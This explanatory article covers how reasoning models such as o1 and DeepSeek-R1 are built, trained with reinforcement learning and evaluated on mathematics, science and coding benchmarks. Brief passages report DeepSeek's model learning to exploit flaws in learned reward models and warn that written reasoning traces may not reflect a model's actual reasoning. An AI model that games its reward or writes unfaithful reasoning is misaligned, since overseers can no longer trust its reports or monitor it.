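# Reasoning models: what early evaluations showed about their reliability, their practical use and their written reasoning

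## What is a reasoning model, and where did the idea come from?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in words, such as sums, guesses, checks and false starts. The training relies mostly on reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a good result and so makes similar attempts more likely. A standard model lacks this training or has its thinking mode switched off. Reasoning models became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first in a series of models designed to "spend more time thinking before they respond".

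The extra text costs money and makes users wait, so much of the early research was about whether it made answers more reliable, and on which kinds of problem. Researchers also studied whether the text accurately described how the model had reached its answer.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary being the next one. A program then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

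A language model produces each token with one pass through the same number of layers, however hard the question. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed large models' trouble with long addition and with predicting a program's output at least partly to this fixed amount of computation. A model that must give a sum immediately has to do all the carrying in a single pass. If it writes out the steps, it gets another pass for each token and can use the results of earlier passes, so the text serves as working memory. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

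Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized this argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer's fixed depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, and writing out T steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, those that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve.

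They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition splits into pieces that a network can work on in parallel, so it needs little depth. The other three appear to require steps done in sequence: composing permutations (for example, tracking the order of five cards through repeated shuffles), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these, networks that answered directly had to be very deep or failed, while networks that wrote out steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

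Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain in power also depends on how many intermediate tokens the model writes. Under standard conjectures, a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input is enough to add a new ability, which is recognising every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. All of these theorems concern what a network could compute with the right settings. They don't show whether training finds those settings, and the early work on that question was experimental.

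### From scratchpads to graded steps

Nye and colleagues' contribution was to train models to fill in a written workspace, which they called a scratchpad, before answering. They trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on sums of one to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely on these longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one, accuracy rose steadily with model size. The scratchpad did not always help. When the team had only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that predicted the output of Python programs directly got 10% right, while one that first traced the program line by line got 5%.

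Large enough models did not need this special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, usually eight, into the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps for a new question. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved from about 18% to about 57% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, accuracy improved very little or fell.

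Wei and colleagues also checked whether extra tokens help by themselves. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all when models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem, and also when they wrote their reasoning after the answer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why dots and words differ. Filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, whereas a chain of thought lets it do more in sequence by reading back its own output, which is strictly more powerful.

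Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then replaced the worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Their method used two prompts, one to draw out the reasoning and another to extract a final answer from it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, and the sentence did not improve results on commonsense questions. But it roughly quadrupled both arithmetic scores without giving the model any information about the task, so the model must already have had much of the ability.

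The next method, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), was to sample 40 chains of thought for each question and take the most common final answer, on the theory that correct chains tend to reach the same answer and incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution did not help, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its solutions, right or wrong.

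All of this left the model itself unchanged. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned a model's own successful reasoning into training data. Its loop has the model attempt every question in a set, fine-tunes the original model on the chains of thought that end in the correct answer, and starts again with the improved version. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a justification, which goes into the training data without the hint. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly. Zelikman and colleagues noted that the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

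A filter of this kind checks only the final answer, so it lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Wei and colleagues had read 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers and found two that reached them by coincidence. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI instead collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A model trained with those judgements solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems, clearly beating one trained on final answers alone.

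### One long attempt or many

Inference compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A model can use more of it in two basic ways. It can write one longer chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones and sometimes correct them, or it can make many separate attempts, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. Separate attempts can run at the same time, which reduces waiting, but none of them can build on another's results.

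Reasoning models rely mainly on longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school students, rising smoothly with the compute used to answer. The graph's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. A developer can also combine long chains with parallel ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a single chain, but the company was experimenting with parallel chains and a majority vote, according to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*.

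Three measures of accuracy go with these choices. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Consensus takes the most common answer among many attempts and scores only that. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four invented problems:

| Correct answer | The five attempts | Attempts correct | Solved at least once | Consensus correct |
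|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 of 5 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 7, 7, 9, 7, 4 | 3 of 5 | yes | yes |
| 30 | 25, 25, 30, 18, 25 | 1 of 5 | yes | no |
| 41 | 40, 44, 40, 39, 40 | 0 of 5 | no | no |

Nine of the 20 attempts are correct, so pass@1, averaged over the attempts, is 45%. Pass@5 is 75% and consensus is 50%. The gap between the last two figures comes from the problem whose answer is 30. The model found that answer, but a user looking at the five attempts would need an outside check, such as an answer key or a program that tests the result, to know which one is correct. Consensus needs no such check, but it does need answers short enough to compare, and it goes wrong whenever the model keeps making the same mistake.

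A model's reported score can change noticeably with the measure used. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and 83% using the consensus answer from 64 attempts.

### The first releases

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, along with o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80% less. The preview could not browse the web or accept files and images, and OpenAI expected its standard model GPT-4o to remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. The full o1 followed in December 2024. On 20 December the company announced o3, skipping the name o2 to avoid a trademark conflict with the mobile carrier O2.

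In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1 at a lower cost. At the end of that month OpenAI released o3-mini, a small version of its next model.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Glover (2025), in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet Combines Quick Responses and Advanced Reasoning*, described it as a hybrid that could answer at once or reason first. Anthropic stressed that "extended thinking" gave the same model more time rather than switching to a different one. Developers set a limit on the number of thinking tokens, though Anthropic warned that the model might not use all of a large budget, especially above 32,000 tokens. This design let researchers compare the same model's answers with and without a long chain of thought. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025.

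These models are now old. The research group Epoch AI keeps a capability index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, o1-preview ranked second of 71 models at its release, and Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page now places it 151st of 247. As of late 2026, leading general-purpose models commonly have a thinking mode. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use an adaptive mode and an effort setting instead of a fixed token budget.

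### Shown, summarised and hidden traces

A reasoning model's trace is the chain of thought it writes for one question. Users cannot always read it. With o1, OpenAI hid the raw trace and showed a summary written by a model.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the trace. It hoped to monitor traces in future, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It argued that this would work only if the model was free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or to please readers. It also did not want to show users an unpolished and possibly objectionable trace. It listed user experience and competitive advantage as further reasons, without saying how much each mattered. The company conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and it trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer. OpenAI acknowledged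 that its case for monitoring assumed the trace was legible and faithful, meaning that it reflected the information the model had relied on.

Anthropic, by contrast, at first showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning trace. It argued that this would make answers easier for users to understand and check, but in the model's system card it reserved the freedom to change course later. According to *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, Anthropic also warned that the visible text might not reflect the model's actual reasoning and could expose flaws for malicious users to exploit.

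The two companies' positions then moved closer. In February 2025 OpenAI began to reveal more of o3-mini's reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic had a smaller model condense long traces, at first only the roughly 5% that were too long to display in full. Anthropic now states in its documentation that users never see the raw chain of thought, and that a setting can leave out even the summary. A summary may be enough for someone who wants to follow an argument, but it is a poor basis for research on traces because it may omit a hint or a mistake that was in the original.

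## How does training teach a model to reason at length?

OpenAI did not publish the method it used to train o1, so the best-documented early case is DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained two models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. R1, the version for general use, came from a longer process that drew on R1-Zero's output.

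Both models learned mainly from verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes by checking the model's answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. This training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits questions with definite answers. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems included no proofs, because a program cannot easily check them.

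### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is the algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model. The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

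A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt's is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only about 0.58, so the update reinforces a rare success on a hard question more strongly than a routine one.

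If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

Clipping is one of two restraints that keep each update small. The algorithm compares how likely an answer is under the model being updated with how likely it was under the model that wrote it, and clipping limits the gain from changing this ratio. With a limit of 0.2, for example, there is no further gain once a good answer has become 1.2 times as likely, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. DeepSeek used a much looser limit of 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. It found that a low limit blocked learning from many tokens, while a very high one could make training unstable.

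The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, an earlier copy of the same model. The penalty for an answer is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for that answer divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when the current model's is twice the reference model's, and about 1.40 when it is ten times as high. DeepSeek multiplied this penalty by only 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a whole run.

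An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each answer's score with a prediction from a second neural network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. These predictions are difficult to make because a reasoning model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual setting but nearly caught up after tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less computation and tuning.

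### What happened when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It rewarded the model for following this format, and gave that reward the same weight as the reward for accuracy. The instructions included no advice on how to reason. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 in total, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

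Over the run, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the consensus of its answers gave 86.7%. Both final scores are above the average for human competitors. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, excluding the base model.

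R1-Zero's traces also grew longer throughout training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. By DeepSeek's count, ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. In one trace, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

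Two details make the change look less spontaneous. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait", almost absent early in training, became frequent only at around the same time, after step 8,000. The base model had also already been trained on many examples of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that its training text, collected from the web, included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may have learned to use a pattern that was already in that text.

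Like the filter in STaR, the accuracy reward checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns 1, while sound reasoning with a slip in its last line earns 0. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade the steps, because the model might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes and because retraining the grader would take more resources. The reward therefore did not require the written reasoning to describe how the model had reached its answer.

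Checking the steps did help in a small artificial setting. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic problems for which all the correct intermediate values were known. Adding a reward for correct steps improved accuracy and reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Most real problems do not come with a complete set of correct intermediate values.

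### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. It was also weak at tasks such as writing, because its training had concentrated on reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It tested each intermediate version:

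| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | Following format instructions, IF-Eval (%) | Open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
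| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable examples for Dev1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept traces that ended in correct answers, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used those rewrites to prompt another model to rewrite more. People then checked the results. The conversational rewriting is why R1 often reasons in the first person. DeepSeek warned that this vivid style mostly reflected the company's design choices, was not evidence of human-like intelligence, and might lead users to trust the model too much.

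The language reward was the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, it stopped the language mixing but slightly lowered coding scores. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) suggests that this trade-off is general. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on tasks new to the base model changed the model's language more than supervised fine-tuning did. Models with the same starting point drifted in different directions and became less legible to one another. The paper also proves that training cannot limit this drift without limiting the expected reward.

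The last stage needed a different kind of reward, since no program can check whether a reply is helpful. DeepSeek trained networks to predict which replies people would prefer or consider safe. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit their flaws when trained with them for longer. In one longer run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

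R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests. It scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, against R1-Zero's 88.1%, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against R1-Zero's 75.8%. DeepSeek accepted some loss of this kind to get a usable model with readable output.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. This is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's output.

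### Why longer answers can earn more reward

Writing out steps lets a transformer do more of them in sequence, as theorems by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal show.

Li and colleagues proved their result by having a transformer simulate a logic circuit one gate at a time. To produce each new token, the network looks up the values of two earlier tokens, applies the gate to them, and writes the result for later passes to use.

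Training with written steps also gives a network more information about how to solve each problem, and that alone might have explained why the training worked. Li and colleagues therefore trained some networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. When composing permutations of five items, these networks mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing, while networks that could read their own steps solved the task.

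Merrill and Sabharwal's results cover four rates of growth in the number of tokens, t, relative to the length of the input, n:

- If t grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is small at best. Li and colleagues give an intuitive reason, which is that so short a chain has few possible contents, and a network could try them all in parallel.
- If t grows in proportion to n, the transformer can recognise the fixed-state patterns mentioned earlier.
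- If t grows with the square of n, it can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- If t can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient solution.

For a 1,000-token input, ignoring constant factors, the first three amounts are about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that the larger amounts are probably impractical for a large model.

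These proofs use simplified transformers, with an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens) and small changes to the architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) review the later work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and report that the main conclusion still holds: transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without one. The exact limits depend on assumptions about attention and numerical precision.

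The theory may explain why R1-Zero's traces grew. On a question that needs many steps in sequence, longer attempts are more likely to succeed, and GRPO then makes similar attempts more common. The theory does not show whether the model was learning to solve problems it could not solve before, or learning to do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

### Does the training add ability or make it more dependable?

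In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, with k in the hundreds or more. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with many attempts.

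The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

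An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts, and training raises this to 90% for the first problem but lowers it to zero for the second. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, but the trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never solve the second, so average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

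A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass every test.

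Yue and colleagues had further evidence that the training drew on abilities the base model already had. The base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, suggesting it could easily have written them itself, though this test covered only two AIME problems. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as attempts increased. Distillation had a different effect, as a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. They limited their conclusion to the methods then in use and left open whether much more training would change it.

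Whichever side is right, higher pass@1 helps someone who asks a question once. The dispute matters more for how far this training can extend a model's abilities. Several later papers argue that Yue and colleagues' measure is too pessimistic about this.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls for large k but dispute what this means. Suppose a model solves a training problem once in eight attempts. It is then practically certain to solve it in 256 attempts, so more practice on the problem cannot raise pass@256. More practice can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%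 to 70.6%.

The researchers also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell despite these gains. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This required changing the algorithm to make the model less likely to repeat failed attempts, since standard GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

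This weakens the argument that a falling pass@256 means training adds no new ability, but it is not strong evidence that training creates entirely new skills. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem would usually count as beyond its reach. The benchmark gains are also modest. Chen and colleagues' full method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems on a 30-problem exam. On two other difficult tests, it only roughly matched the base model.

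Cai and colleagues took a different approach to questions that a model always fails. They had a stronger model write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what the weaker model could solve, fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions, and then trained it with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen 9.8 points from its starting value, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, because the new solutions came from the stronger model, but it also shows that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of teaching.

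The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those and on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses were excluded. The researchers suggest that Yang Yue and colleagues saw no gain in their April 2025 paper because the base models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics and code. This explanation is plausible but untested at full scale, since the models Zhang and colleagues trained had only 100 million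 parameters and worked on artificial problems.

Better reliability can produce what looks like a new ability. If a solution needs 30 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about one time in five. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training on simpler skills lets a model combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce. On this view, the two sides disagree partly about whether a dependable combination of old skills counts as a new ability.

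More recent work looks at which parts of an answer the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model's pass@1 was 10.0% and the trained model's was 19.3%. With the substitutions, the base model reached 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect as the substitutions later in the answer.

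The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once something else had made a few choices for it. But those choices had large effects because each one changed the text that followed, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The experiment is also evidence against the simplest account of the training, that it only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. The researchers tested a sampling method that does this directly, and it gave no consistent gain on the AIME. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) nevertheless supports the more sceptical side. It finds that training improved arithmetic by changing which tokens the model finally chose rather than how the network internally represented errors in its reasoning.

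*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a consensus that the training makes a model more consistent where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That fits most of the evidence, but Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the experiments by Chen, Cai and Zhang and Lu's teams used models of about 8 billion or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and no comparable published test shows how much of its ability was already present in its base model.

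## How good were the first models at mathematics, science and code?

OpenAI's launch results showed large gains over its standard model, GPT-4o, in competition mathematics, programming and physics, and much smaller gains in biology and general knowledge. The results cover three systems: o1-preview, which the public could use immediately; the full o1, which OpenAI released three months later; and a version of o1 with extra training in programming, which took part in a coding olympiad. Most of the headline scores are for the full o1, which OpenAI ran at its highest compute setting.

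### Launch scores

These scores are for one attempt per question, except where marked:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, consensus of 64 attempts (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, all questions (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics (%) | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry (%) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
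| GPQA Diamond, biology (%) | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text and slightly lower in the table. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved an average of 11.1 out of 15. OpenAI also announced that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States, but it based this claim on a score of 13.9, or 93%. To get that score, the company sampled 1,000 answers to each problem, where a student gets one attempt, and used a learned scoring function to choose among them.

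OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to outscore them. The company cautioned that this showed only that o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Its gain over GPT-4o was 33 percentage points in physics but less than 8 in biology, perhaps because the physics questions need more calculation. Taking the consensus of repeated attempts raised o1's overall GPQA score by less than one point, compared with nine on the AIME, so o1 evidently tended to repeat the same mistake when it got a science question wrong.

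OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and allowed ten submissions. In these simulations, o1 earned a higher rating than 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o earned a higher rating than 11%. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

The version with extra programming training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the same conditions as the human contestants. It had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The system wrote many more than 50 candidate programs and chose which to submit based on a learned score and on how they performed on the public test cases and on tests the model had written. Choosing at random would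 have earned 156 points on average.

When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal, without any selection method. This is close to measuring pass@10,000, with the contest's grader checking the submissions.

### What the compute curves show

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used to answer and the other against the compute used in reinforcement learning. In both, accuracy rises smoothly when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If, for example, each tenfold increase in compute added 15 percentage points, going from 45% to 75% would take 100 times as much compute.

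A developer pays for training compute once, and every later answer benefits from it, but longer thinking adds a cost to every question. The curves also cover only one exam, which has short numerical answers. They don't show how far the rise would continue or whether it would be as smooth on other kinds of work.

Extra compute alone probably does not explain o1's results. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) compared o1 with other ways of spending more compute on an answer, in mathematics, coding and commonsense reasoning. These included best-of-N, in which a scoring model picks the best of many attempts, and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own draft. o1 did better on most tasks. Best-of-N helped only a little, partly because its results depended on how good the scoring model was. An agent workflow, which organises the job as a series of steps,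 improved results on every task. In the study, o1 relied mainly on dividing problems into parts and refining its own work.

### Had the models seen the problems before?

High scores could also be due to contamination, which means that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The 2024 AIME took place months before o1's launch, and its problems and solutions were on the web. A model trained on them could repeat an answer or follow a memorized solution, but fail on a new problem of the same difficulty.

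Memorization probably doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o came from the same company and was probably trained on much of the same text, yet it solved only about a tenth of the problems. A model that had memorized an answer also shouldn't need more and more compute to produce it. Memorization could still have inflated the scores somewhat.

Li, Luo and Pan (2024), in *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing*, tested o1-mini for contamination by giving it two sets of 60 problems that they considered similar in difficulty. One set came from the past decade of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, and the other came from the training camp for China's national team. The IMO problems are easier to find online, so if o1-mini relied on memory, it should have done much better on them.

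The researchers first graded o1-mini's full written solutions out of seven points, as the olympiad does. But the model struggled to give rigorous arguments, so they switched to checking final answers and excluded proof-only problems. It got 19 of the remaining 37 IMO problems right (51.4%) and 24 of the 50 camp problems (48%).

Li, Luo and Pan concluded that there was no significant evidence of memorisation. Their evidence is weaker than they suggested, because their formula for statistical significance leaves out the number of problems. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 18 points in favour of the camp problems to about 25 points in favour of the IMO problems, which is wide enough to include a sizeable effect of memory. The results still count against the view that o1-mini could solve only famous problems. Researchers at Apple later compared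 scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for a similar purpose.

The type of problem mattered much more than its source. In both sets, o1-mini correctly answered about 70% of "search" problems, which ask for all the numbers or functions with some property, but only about 22% of "solve" problems, which involve solving equations or finding a best possible value. Its written solutions suggest why. One search problem asked which composite numbers have a certain pattern in their divisors. o1-mini tested the integers up to 18 and some larger numbers, noticed that only powers of primes worked, and proved that all such powers do. It gave only examples to rule out every other number, although graders usually award the most points for that part.

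Trying small cases was less useful when a problem needed a strategy. In one such problem, a snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, with one hidden monster in every row except the first and last. It goes back to the start whenever it meets a monster. The snail can always cross within three attempts by using the fact that each monster it finds makes the rest of that row safe. o1-mini proposed trying the columns one at a time and answered 2,023.

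### Common and rare versions of a task

Training data can affect accuracy even when it does not contain the test question. Language models first learn to predict text, so they may do better when the right answer is a likely sentence or the task is common on the web. McCoy, Yao and colleagues had found both effects in earlier models, and in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) they tested whether o1-preview still showed them.

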